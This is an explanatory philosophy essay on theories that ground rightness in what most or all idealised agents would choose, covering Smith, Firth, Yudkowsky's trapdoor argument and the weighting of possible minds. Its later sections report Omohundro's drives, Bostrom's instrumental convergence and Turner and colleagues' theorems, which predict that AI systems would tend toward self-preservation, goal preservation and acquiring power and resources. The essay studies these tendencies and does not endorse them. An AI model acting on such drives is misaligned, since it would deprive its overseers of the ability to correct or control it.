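# Defining right action by what most or all agents would choose: the proposals and how they fail

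## What it means to define right action by what many agents would choose

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Some metaethical theories hold that an act is right because most or all agents of some kind would choose it, desire it or approve of it, usually on the assumption that they know more and reason better than they actually do. An agent here is any being that has desires and acts on beliefs about how to satisfy them. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* traces one branch of this idea to David Hume and Adam Smith, who explained correct moral judgement by the responses of a suitably placed spectator.

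Suppose Ana has promised to help her friend Ben move house on Saturday afternoon. On Friday, someone offers her a ticket to a concert at the same time. May she break the promise?

Someone who defines rightness by agreement would settle this by asking what a certain group of agents would choose for a person in Ana's position. Suppose the group is all living adults, each counting equally, and two thirds of them must agree. Each adult is imagined to know the relevant facts (how much Ben depends on her, whether anyone else can carry the piano) and to think them over calmly. If 80 per cent would then choose keeping the promise, keeping it is right. No other fact about promises is needed to support that conclusion, because on this definition rightness consists in the agreement.

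### The common form

An act is right in given circumstances if and only if at least a share *q* of the agents in class *K*, weighted by *w* and idealised in way *I*, would choose it.

In a finite class, each agent *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The value *c*ᵢ is 1 if the idealised version of that agent would choose the act, and 0 if not. The act is right when *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ is at least *q*. In Ana's case the sum is 0.8 and *q* is about 0.67.

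The form defines "right", but the question about Ana used "may", so a theorist needs a further rule to connect the two. A simple rule is that an act is wrong when at least a share *q* would choose against it, and permissible otherwise. This step is easy to leave out. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Michael Smith concedes that his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* analysed rightness without making clear how it relates to wrongness, permissibility and obligation.

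This form of definition has a close precedent in David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989). On Lewis's rough definition, a thing of the right sort is a value exactly when people like us would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He then lists what the definition leaves open: what attitude valuing is, what category of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily or only contingently. He does not list weights or a threshold, which a theorist needs once members of the group disagree.

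### The five choices

**The agent class** is the set of agents whose choices count. It can be as narrow as living humans or as wide as every possible mind, and some theorists care a great deal about the difference between actual and possible agents. Smith imagines that every actual agent wants only one thing for its own sake, as much pleasure in the world as possible. He considers even that agreement an accident, since everyone might have wanted something else, so he counts every possible being whose desires survive rational criticism. The class can also depend on the definition itself. One commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Invisible Frameworks* (2008), an essay on a blogger's attempt at an objective morality, suggests calling an act moral when a supermajority of the agents who accept this definition consider it moral.

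**The weighting** sets how much each agent, or each kind of agent, counts. Suppose 70 of 100 agents share one set of goals and would keep the promise, while the other 30 divide evenly among three other sets of goals and would break it. If each agent counts equally, keeping the promise gets a share of 0.70, enough for a two-thirds rule. If each set of goals counts equally, keeping it gets 0.25 and breaking it gets 0.75. This reverses the verdict, although the agents' choices are the same. Counting each agent equally seems natural for living humans, but possible minds have no population to count. As Yudkowsky points out, one has to put some weighting over the space of minds before "a supermajority" has a definite meaning.

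**The threshold** is the share that must agree. It can be a bare majority, a supermajority such as two thirds, or everyone. If everyone must agree, the weights do not affect the result, provided each agent's weight is greater than zero.

**The idealisation** is the set of improvements that the theorist imagines in agents before counting their choices. The usual improvement is better information, and some versions require more of it than others. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, describes a person who leaves a building when the fire alarm sounds, though there is no fire. She acts rationally on the information she has, but a fully informed agent would know that there was no fire. Theorists who idealise generally require full information, and many also require that the agent reasons without error, has coherent desires and is not depressed or apathetic.

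The one improvement theorists cannot make to the agents is to stipulate that they get the moral answer right. Sobel and Ben-Moshe both note that a theorist who counts only agents who reach the approved conclusions has assumed the answer in advance.

Ana should look up Ben's new address, but a fully informed Ana wouldn't, because she would already know it. Smith therefore distinguishes an idealised self who serves as an exemplar, to be copied, from one who serves as an advisor, and he prefers the advisor. Hubin, in *Converging on values*, likewise describes Smith as holding that the desires that matter are those a fully rational agent would have about what the actual agent does.

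**The attitude** is the response that the theorist counts, such as choice, desire or approval. These can differ in the same person. Ben's uncle might choose to keep a promise because he fears gossip, while wanting to be at the concert and approving of other people who keep their word. Choice is a selection among the options on offer. Desire is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a state that tends to make a person act, feel and think in certain ways, so someone who desires tea will typically make a cup or feel the urge to. Approval is the easiest of the three to direct at a stranger's conduct.

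The main proposals differ in which agents they consider and which of those agents' responses matter. Smith appeals to what all fully rational agents would want for its own sake. Roderick Firth, whose formula Ben-Moshe quotes, defines ethical terms by how any ideal observer would react. An ideal observer is a hypothetical judge who knows all the non-ethical facts. A blogger called Roko, whose proposal Yudkowsky discusses, appeals to universal instrumental values, which are the things nearly every agent would pursue as a means. *The Definition of Morality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines "morality" in its normative sense as a code of conduct that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions.

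The table also includes coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were better informed and more reflective. He offered it as a target for a powerful AI system, not as a definition of "right", but specifying it requires the same choices.

| Proposal | Class | Weighting | Threshold | Idealisation | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational agents | Every possible agent | Not needed | Everyone | No relevant ignorance or error; coherent desires | Desire for something for its own sake |
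| Ideal observers | Every ideal observer | Not needed | Everyone | Knowledge of all non-ethical facts, vividly grasped | A specified reaction, such as approval |
| Universal instrumental values | All possible agents | Needed, not supplied | "Universal"; in Yudkowsky's reading, a supermajority | None stated | Pursuit as a means |
| A code for rational people | All rational people | Not needed | Everyone | "Specified conditions" | Putting a code forward |
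| Coherent extrapolated volition | All humans | Left open | Wishes must cohere; no fixed share | Better informed, more reflective | Wanting |

### Final and instrumental desires

Two of the rows depend on the distinction between final and instrumental desires. A final desire, which other writers call "intrinsic" or "terminal", is a desire for something for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means. Ana's desire to keep her promise is final if she simply cares about keeping her word, and instrumental if she wants to keep it because she hopes for Ben's help next year.

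Smith accepts an account of action on which final desires combine with beliefs about means to produce action. In a rational agent, the strength of an instrumental desire depends on both, and the simplest rule is to multiply the strength of the final desire by the agent's confidence in the means. If Ana's final desire for Ben's goodwill has strength 10, and she is 60 per cent confident that turning up on Saturday will secure it, her instrumental desire to turn up has strength 6. If she then learns that Ben has hired movers and her confidence falls to 10 per cent, the instrumental desire falls to 1, while the final desire stays at 10.

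So instrumental desires come and go with circumstances and beliefs. People can also share an instrumental desire while having different final desires. In an example from Yudkowsky, one person wants to drive somewhere to get chocolate and another to attend a dinner party, so both want a car. They would agree in a survey of instrumental desires but not in one of final desires.

### One slice of cake

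Even when two people agree in what they want, it may be unclear what they agree on. Suppose Ana and Ben have one slice of cake between them.

If Ana and Ben both want Ben to have a slice of cake, a single state of the world would satisfy them both. In that sense their desires agree, but Ben wants cake for himself and Ana does not. If instead each wants to eat the slice, they want the same kind of thing for themselves, but no state of the world can satisfy both. Philosophers say that desires of this second kind have the same *de se* content, from the Latin for "about oneself". The example is adapted from Sobel, who reads Smith as looking for agreement in *de se* content. In the simplest case of such agreement, every fully rational agent would want only its own pleasure. These agents would agree about what sort of thing is desirable, but they might still fight over it.

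The phrase "would choose it" in the common form covers both readings, and they can give different verdicts on the promise. Ben wants Ana to come on Saturday and carry boxes, but if he were in her place, with a ticket to the concert, he might want to go to the concert.

Whether people agree also depends on how specifically we describe what they agree on. Two people may both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or may both just want to listen to music. Sobel calls the more specific agreement thicker, and says that some very thin agreement can probably always be found, such as a shared desire to live a good life. Yudkowsky similarly points out that the number of agents who do X depends on where one draws the boundaries of X. In the same class of agents, the share who would choose "keep the promise to Ben" may be very different from the share who would choose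 "be a decent friend".

### Agreement as ground and agreement as evidence

The common form uses "if and only if", which leaves open which side explains the other. When an exit poll and a ballot count favour the same candidate, the poll is evidence that she won, but the votes make her the winner. Philosophers call the relation between the votes and her win grounding.

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, distinguishes two views of ideal observers. On the first, they are good at detecting which acts are already right. On the second, which he defends, acts are right because an ideal observer would have favourable attitudes towards them. Someone who holds the first view can accept every instance of the common form and still believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. The theories at issue here are grounding theories, like the second view.

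One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the whole class choosing differently in the same circumstances. If agreement is only evidence of rightness, the act is as right as it was and the agents have become worse at detecting it. If agreement grounds rightness, the act's status may change too, depending on the last item in Lewis's list, because a definition can be tied to the dispositions we actually have. Lewis holds that his own theory does not quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, though he admits that it "comes too close for comfort".

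### What draws people to these theories

Many philosophers want moral claims to be objectively true or false but do not want to believe in non-natural properties, which are properties beyond anything science and psychology describe. G. E. Moore thought goodness was such a property. A theory built on agreement offers a way to do without such properties. Lewis says that his version reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology and uses only things we already needed to believe in. Such a theory is still objective in at least a modest sense. Yudkowsky observes that the question of how many agents do X has the same answer whoever asks it, once someone has fixed the weighting and the description of the acts. Ben-Moshe notes that actual agents may fall short of the ideal conditions and so might be wrong even collectively, which means that a whole society's approval of slavery would not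 make slavery right.

A second attraction is the link to motivation. In his contribution to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Smith sets out three claims that look plausible separately: moral judgements express beliefs; anyone who makes a moral judgement has, at least normally, some motivation to act on it; and motivation requires desire. Together they seem to clash because, on the Humean view, beliefs and desires are separate states, so no belief should bring a desire with it.

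If "right" means what one would desire after reasoning well, the clash looks less serious. Someone who believes that keeping the promise is right then believes that they would want to keep it if they reasoned well, and they are irrational if they have no desire at all to keep it. Smith allows that people can fail in this way when despair or exhaustion leaves them unmoved by what they judge good.

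Defining right action this way is also a response to relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a person or a culture. In the same paper, Smith contrasts moral disputes with disputes about taste. If one person prefers Turner's paintings and another prefers Pollock's, both may be content to disagree, but people are much less willing to do so over how far justice should outweigh self-interest. Smith also discusses Philippa Foot's example of the citizens who defended Leningrad under siege. They loved their city because they had grown up in it, and they had no reason to think that a Berliner who loved Berlin was making a mistake. Smith thinks we do suppose that a person who cares nothing for justice is making a mistake. If every rational agent would want justice after reasoning well, regardless of where they started, there is something for that person to be mistaken about.

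## Whether all possible minds could agree on anything

The widest class of agents is the class of all possible minds. It includes every human, every alien that could have evolved and every thinking machine that someone could build, whatever it wants. Agreement across that class would not depend on human peculiarities. Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument would convince every possible mind, and the same reasoning implies that no act would be chosen by every possible mind.

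### A mind with a trapdoor

Yudkowsky's reasoning has five steps, though he leaves the fourth unstated.

1. A mind is a physical system, so whatever it believes or decides happens somewhere in its parts.
2. Accepting an argument is therefore a physical event. In an artificial mind, it might consist in one transistor putting out +3 volts.
3. For any physical system that does one thing at a given moment, there could be a nearly identical system that does another. Yudkowsky imagines a trapdoor beneath the transistor. At the critical moment a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this system rejects the argument.
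4. The altered system is still a mind.
5. So for any argument, some possible mind rejects it.

The grey man breaks no law of physics, because the builders put him there. Anyone who thinks some argument would persuade every mind has to suppose that something would stop him, although nobody built anything to do so. Yudkowsky suspects people find this natural because they picture a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that could read the mind's program and overrule it. He holds that the program is the mind, so there is no such core.

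The same result follows for acts if the trapdoor is under the part of the system that makes choices. In Yudkowsky's example, some possible mind wants above all not to press a green button, whatever the button does. If an act is right only when every possible mind would choose it, then no act is right. No act is wrong either, if an act is wrong only when every possible mind would choose against it, because some possible mind would choose it. The definition would therefore permit Ana to keep her promise to Ben, break it, or burn his house down.

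One commenter on the essay objects to the fourth step. If a computer copy of a person were wired to a device that reset it whenever somebody asked whether the sky is blue, the commenter would call the copy a mind and the device something outside it. One could also say that the grey man is outside the mind. But this objection works only if the refusal comes from a separate part. A builder could spread the same disposition through the whole system, leaving no separate part to exclude.

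Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If we count only those that can be fully described in a trillion bits, there are roughly two to the power of a trillion, so a claim about every mind has that many chances to be false.

The counting argument would be strong if each mind had some chance of rejecting a given argument, independently of the others. Suppose that chance were one in a million. The probability that ten million minds all accepted the argument would be 0.999999 multiplied by itself ten million times, or about 0.00005. For two to the power of a trillion minds, it would be practically zero. But the calculation needs a chance above zero and independent trials, and having many minds guarantees neither. As another commenter points out, "all numbers from one to a trillion are positive" is true despite having a trillion chances to be false. Likewise, every mind in Yudkowsky's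 class has a description of at most a trillion bits, because he defined the class that way. The counting argument may be a reason to distrust a generalisation picked at random, but it is the trapdoor that produces an actual exception.

### The comparison with mathematics

Roko, whose proposal about universal instrumental values Yudkowsky had criticised, restated the argument in terms of Turing machines, idealised computers that follow fixed rules. Let Z(X) be the output of machine Z given moral theory X.

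- **Definition:** X is objectively right if and only if Z(X) is "I agree" for every Turing machine Z.
- **Fact:** There is a Turing machine that outputs "I disagree" whatever it receives.
- **Conclusion:** No moral theory is objectively right.

The conclusion follows, but the machine in the second line would also output "I disagree" when given "2 + 2 = 4". Roko rejected the definition, and Yudkowsky doesn't accept it either. He concludes that objectivity, wherever it comes from, cannot depend on persuading every physically possible mind.

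Nothing in mathematics or science persuades every possible mind. Lewis Carroll's Tortoise accepts A and "if A then B", but still declines to accept B. If we add a further premise, the Tortoise can accept that too and decline again. Yudkowsky gives an example from probability. A mind that has drawn four red balls and one white ball from a barrel uses Laplace's rule to put the probability that the next ball is red at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Another mind can follow the same laws of probability and arrive at 2/7 if, for example, it was certain from the start that every draw has a 2/7 chance of being red. No run of red balls will ever change that mind's prediction.

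If dissent from some possible mind were enough to make a claim untrue, arithmetic would not be true either. So the trapdoor does not disprove moral truth, and someone who believes that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks can ignore it, just as mathematicians can ignore the Tortoise because nobody's assent makes a theorem true. The trapdoor is a more serious problem for someone who defines rightness by agreement. On a grounding theory, an act is right because agents assent to it, so every dissenter the theorist has agreed to count matters.

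### Minds that can function

An obvious response is to count fewer minds. Several readers of the essay protested that nobody had ever hoped to persuade irrational minds, and the case for agreement among fully rational agents needs separate treatment. A weaker restriction is to count only minds that can function in the world. Phil Goetz, commenting on the essay, complains that Yudkowsky uses "mind" to mean something like any computable function. Goetz thinks it should mean a program that controls an agent with goals. He adds that the real world limits what such programs can be like, and limits them further if they have to look after themselves or compete for resources.

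A possible mind could reason that it does not want to die, that it will die if it drinks this poison, and that it should therefore drink it. It would then drink the poison and die, which would remove it from the class of minds. One participant in a later debate about the essay proposed counting only functioning minds, meaning those that tend to get what they desire more often than if they did not desire it. These minds may well all agree on some logic and mathematics, even if all possible minds do not.

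Even this agreement is incomplete. Kaj Sotala replied that a mind can do well by refusing to accept certain arguments, as people do when their salary depends on not understanding something. More importantly for ethics, the poison-drinker is mistaken about means, because it wants to live but chooses an act that will kill it. A mind that wants only paperclips, and reasons well about how to get them, makes no such mistake. The need to survive rules out a few final desires, such as the desire to die at once, but leaves most others.

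### What "most minds" could mean

The theorist could instead require agreement from only two thirds of all possible minds. A handful of machines with trapdoors would then not prevent the threshold from being met. But what counts as two thirds depends on how possible minds are weighted, and the set of possible minds has no built-in weighting.

If there is no limit on the length of a description, there are infinitely many possible minds, and they cannot all have the same weight, because the weights must add up to one. Equal positive weights, however small, would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. Counting along a list does not help either, because the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose infinitely many minds would keep Ana's promise and infinitely many would break it. The share of keepers approaches one half if the list alternates between keepers and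 breakers, and two thirds if it has two keepers for every breaker, though both lists contain every mind exactly once.

Equal weights are possible if descriptions have a maximum length, but the weights then apply to descriptions, and one mind may have many of them. Suppose a computer reads a description from the front and ignores everything after the point where the mind is complete. There are 1,024 descriptions of exactly ten bits. A mind that needs four bits leaves the other six free to vary, so it has 64 descriptions, while a mind that needs five bits has 32. Weighting every description equally therefore gives simpler minds more weight, and each extra bit that a mind needs halves its weight.

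### Every goal has a reverse

Some conclusions about "most minds" hold under many ways of weighting possible minds. The conclusion that most undermines hopes of agreement comes from pairing each goal with its opposite.

A function *u* can represent a mind's goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the mind prefers. The reverse goal, −*u*, changes the sign of every number and so reverses the ranking. If one mind wants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, its reverse wants as much pain and as little pleasure as possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong describes a similar "anti-agent", whose only goal is to thwart another agent's goals, and notes that vengeful humans already come close to this.

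Now suppose that every goal has the same weight as its reverse. The table shows a small example with two outcomes, one where Ben gets help with his move and one where he doesn't.

| Goal | Ben gets help | Ben gets no help | Preferred outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 5 | 2 | Help | 0.30 |
| −*u* | −5 | −2 | No help | 0.30 |
| *v* | 1 | 4 | No help | 0.15 |
| −*v* | −1 | −4 | Help | 0.15 |
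| *t* | 3 | 3 | Neither | 0.05 |
| −*t* | −3 | −3 | Neither | 0.05 |

Minds that prefer help have a total weight of 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. Minds that prefer no help also have 0.45, and indifferent minds have the remaining 0.10.

The same thing happens with any number of goals and any two outcomes, A and B. Whenever *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B), −*u*(A) is less than −*u*(B), so each goal that favours A is matched by one of equal weight that favours B. If *T* is the weight of the indifferent minds, each side has (1 − *T*)/2, which is never more than one half. So no outcome gets a bare majority over any other, let alone a supermajority, even when the choice is between a flourishing world and one in which everyone is in agony.

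This result is about which outcomes minds prefer, so it does not rule out agreement on means. A mind and its reverse might both want money, to spend on opposite projects. The result also assumes that a goal and its reverse have equal weight. An anti-agent is a reason to think the reverse is possible, but not that it should count for as much.

### Weighting goals by simplicity

Counting descriptions equally favoured simple minds, so suppose the theorist likewise gives simpler goals more weight. Let *K*(*u*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the goal *u* in some fixed programming language, and let the weight of *u* be proportional to 2 to the power −*K*(*u*).

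A program for −*u* can consist of the program for *u* plus an instruction to change the sign. Suppose this instruction never costs more than *c* bits. Then no goal can have more than 2^*c* times the weight of its reverse. Add up the weights of all the goals that favour A, and the total is at most 2^*c* times the total for B. So among minds that have a preference, the share on A's side is at most

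2^*c* / (1 + 2^*c*).

If reversal takes no extra bits, *c* is 0 and the share is at most one half, as before. If it takes one, the share can reach two thirds, which is just enough for a two-thirds rule. With two bits the maximum is four fifths, and with ten bits it is over 99.9 per cent.

These figures are upper limits. When *c* is 1, A's share reaches two thirds only if every goal that favours A is exactly one bit simpler than its reverse and no minds are indifferent. If a tenth of the total weight were indifferent, A's share would be at most 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6, which falls short of the two-thirds rule. So simplicity makes a supermajority possible but gives no reason to expect one.

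Weighting minds by simplicity also makes the verdict depend on the programming language used to describe them. A mind that maximises pleasure may be one bit simpler than a mind that minimises it if the language has a built-in command for "maximise", and one bit more complex if the built-in command is "minimise" instead. It would be strange if the wrongness of torture depended on which language a theorist chose.

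### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could use all of this skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis counts against giving more weight to intelligent minds in the hope that they cluster around good goals.

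Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for complex goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long. He finds support for the thesis in Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate, since no discovery would then produce a new final desire by itself. But he does not rely on Hume, because even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

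The thesis is also compatible with moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but notes that the man may still be superb at planning. So a theorist who claims that intelligent agents would come to agree has to mean more by "intelligent" than Bostrom does.

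Armstrong defends a narrower thesis, which leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for any agent to act on efficiently, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. His argument uses an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone built an oracle and attached it to a less intelligent agent with any of the remaining goals, the agent could ask what each available act would lead to and pick the one that best serves its goal. The combined system would then be superintelligent and have that goal. To deny the thesis, a critic has to say that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would stop working when attached to an agent with the wrong goal.

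This is a good argument that intelligent minds with strange goals are possible, provided their builders can specify those goals. It shows only that such minds are possible, and Armstrong says explicitly that his thesis is about which agents can exist. That is enough to rule out unanimity among intelligent minds, but a supermajority would remain if the strange minds had little weight.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that goals are so easy to specify. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, or whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts when it could not hold any paper. Programmers cannot settle every such question beforehand, so a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal is. Learning seems to need a standard of success, which then looks like the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard,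 so that the mind adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed.

Petersen then argues that a coherent planner has to cooperate with its own future selves, and that for software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. He also sees no sharp line between the mind's goals and its designers' goals, or between the designers' goals and everyone else's. He thinks a mind that looks for coherence among all these goals is plausibly already reasoning ethically.

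If he is right, the reversal result no longer applies to minds of this sort. Two of them might begin with vague and opposite goals, but learning would move both towards the same goals. The weak point is the step from blurred boundaries between agents to concern for others. A mind may know exactly what its designers wanted, and see no deep difference between itself and them, without being moved by their wishes. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. He also concedes that the argument does not cover minds with goals simple enough to write down in full, and he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

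### Minds that evolved

The theorist might find more agreement among minds that evolution has produced. Bostrom would not be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, temperature, injury, predators and its offspring. One from a social species might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

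But many of these motives are like Ana and Ben each wanting to eat the same slice of cake. Each alien cares about its own young and its own group. Two species could have exactly the same kinds of desire, including group loyalty, and go to war because of them.

A hope for deeper agreement appears in Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, a list of views that Wei Dai finds credible without being sure of any:

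1. Most intelligent beings share similar preferences, because there are facts about what to prefer and successful civilisations tend to discover them.
2. There are facts about what everyone should value, but they move only part of each mind, so most beings end up with some shared values and some of their own.
3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences.
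4. There are no facts of that kind either, but each person's reflection settles on a stable set of values.
5. Reflection does not settle even for one person. The result might depend on whether they had a cup of coffee first.
6. There are no facts about what anyone should do or want, or even about what is rational.

Only the first alternative gives reason to expect broad agreement in final desires, though the second gives reason to expect some. A commenter points out that evolution could also make preferences similar, even if there are no facts about what to prefer. That would work equally well for a theory that grounds rightness in agreement, since the theory requires only agreement, whatever its cause.

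Roko once gave some credence to an even stronger view. In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* (2010), he defines strong moral realism as the claim that all or almost all beings, given enough computing power and scientific knowledge, would agree on what state the universe ought to be in and would therefore help bring it about. He was answering the philosopher Toby Ord, who had cited a survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Roko replied that most of them mean something much weaker, which gives no reason to expect aliens to agree with us.

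Roko's "therefore" needs a separate argument. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky considered imaginary aliens who prize eating babies. He thought they could agree with humans on every fact, including which acts are moral, and still not be moved by morality or inclined to help.

Charles Darwin had already imagined how much evolved consciences might differ. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Darwin thought such creatures would still have some feeling of right and wrong, though they would disagree with us about which acts are right.

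Ord replied to Roko that strong moral realism is a prediction about the biology or sociology of aliens rather than a philosophical claim. He said very intelligent beings might fail to accept a true moral claim, just as they might fail to accept a true mathematical one. He thought the prediction was false, but would not have been surprised by considerable agreement among very different beings.

We have no alien consciences to examine, and the evidence from Earth is indirect. Unrelated lineages often evolve similar solutions to the same problem. Cacti in the Americas and euphorbias in Africa evolved similar water-storing stems, and penguins and seals both evolved flippers. Social life may also pose problems that favour similar motives everywhere, although Darwin's bees are social too, and their way of reproducing favours killing their brothers.

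Even a complete survey of evolved minds would need a rule for weighting their answers. If one hive-dwelling species outnumbered all the others combined, counting species equally and counting individuals equally could give opposite verdicts on whether it is right to kill one's brothers.

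## Treating what nearly every agent finds useful as good in itself

Even minds with opposite goals can want the same means, such as money. In 2008 the blogger Roko Mijic tried to build an objective ethics on this kind of agreement. He proposed identifying the universal instrumental values, which nearly every agent would pursue as means, and adopting them as final values. His blog is no longer online, and the proposal survives mainly in Yudkowsky's criticism and the discussion that followed, which Roko joined.

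Roko contrasted his values with the philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth and knowledge. He thought his own were more objective because they would not depend on the goals of any one kind of creature. He regarded the work as unfinished and described it as an attempt to formalise transhumanism, the philosophy that favours using technology to extend human abilities. He would not have given these values to a powerful AI system, preferring coherent extrapolated volition.

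The proposal combines a factual claim, that certain things are useful to nearly every agent, with a recommendation to want those things for their own sake. The claim is limited to nearly every agent because there is no act that all possible minds would choose, but Yudkowsky grants that under some weightings a supermajority would press a button that gave them free energy. Someone could accept the factual claim and see no reason to follow the recommendation.

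### Why means can converge when ends do not

Also in 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would have certain "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves, protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. One reader of Yudkowsky's criticism asked whether Roko's values were just Omohundro's drives under another name. The two ideas overlap heavily, but Omohundro was predicting and warning about what machines would do, while Roko was recommending what we should value.

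Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on Omohundro's papers, holds that some things would make agents more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent with a goal for next year will usually be more likely to achieve it if it still exists then and still has the goal.

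Bostrom allows many exceptions to the claim that nearly every agent finds certain things useful. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, for which it has little further use. Handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms, although the looms made textile production more efficient.

A small example shows how agents can agree about means while disagreeing about everything else. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to outcome A, and the right path leads to a room where the agent can choose between B and C. Each agent ranks the three outcomes without ties, cares about nothing else, and takes the path to its favourite. There are six possible rankings, which form three pairs of opposites.

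| Ranking | Path taken | Reverse ranking | Path taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Left | C, B, A | Right |
| A, C, B | Left | B, C, A | Right |
| B, A, C | Right | C, A, B | Right |

Four of the six rankings favour the right path. More generally, if the right path offers a choice of *n* outcomes, an agent goes left only when A is its favourite among all *n* + 1. If every ranking is equally likely, that happens once in *n* + 1 cases, so the share going right is

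*n* / (*n* + 1).

This is two thirds when *n* is 2, 90 per cent when *n* is 9, and 99 per cent when *n* is 99.

The last row of the table shows why pairing each goal with its reverse does not prevent this sort of agreement. The two agents in that row disagree about every pair of outcomes, but both go right because each prefers some outcome there to A.

The size of the majority still depends on the weighting. If we require only that each ranking has the same weight as its reverse, the right path's guaranteed minimum share is one half, because all the weight could fall on the first two rows, where agents split evenly between left and right.

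### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved results of this kind for a much larger class of situations in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, actions that move an agent between states, and a reward for each state. The rewards represent the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the most reward possible over time.

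One way to define "most goals" is to take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions make each action optimal. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and we can relabel the states so that everything it could do after going left matches something it could do after going right. Then, under some conditions on how the left and right regions connect, going right is optimal in at least as many versions as going left.

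The proof is to take any version in which left is strictly better and exchange the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts on the right. Right is then strictly better. Different versions that favor left become different versions that favor right, so left can't be better in more versions than right is. In the fork example, exchanging A and B turns the ranking A, B, C into B, A, C, and turns A, C, B into B, C, A.

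Turner and colleagues also give a definition of power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can't change. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over possible assignments of rewards. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state in which the agent can stay permanently or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3.

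In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Turner and colleagues treat this ending as a single state that the player can never leave, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. For agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, although most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

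These theorems support part of Roko's factual claim, but "at least as many" is weaker than a supermajority. The count also gives every shuffled version the same weight, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be likelier in practice. The results cover only optimal behaviour in finite models. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

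### Whether agents would pursue what is useful

Several philosophers have since disputed how far instrumental convergence goes. They write mainly about whether advanced AI would be dangerous, but their arguments also bear on which values could pass Roko's test.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve many things, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Roko's phrase "instrumental value" covers both, although a list of what is useful to have can differ from a list of what is rational to pursue.

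Gallow then asks what we could predict about an agent whose desires were random. How much the agent wants each way the world could be is a number drawn at random. The draws are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below. Gallow proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, in a decision with no later stages, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. No such act can be the best choice for more than half of these agents, since the best act must be preferred to each of the others. A two-thirds rule would therefore never select one.

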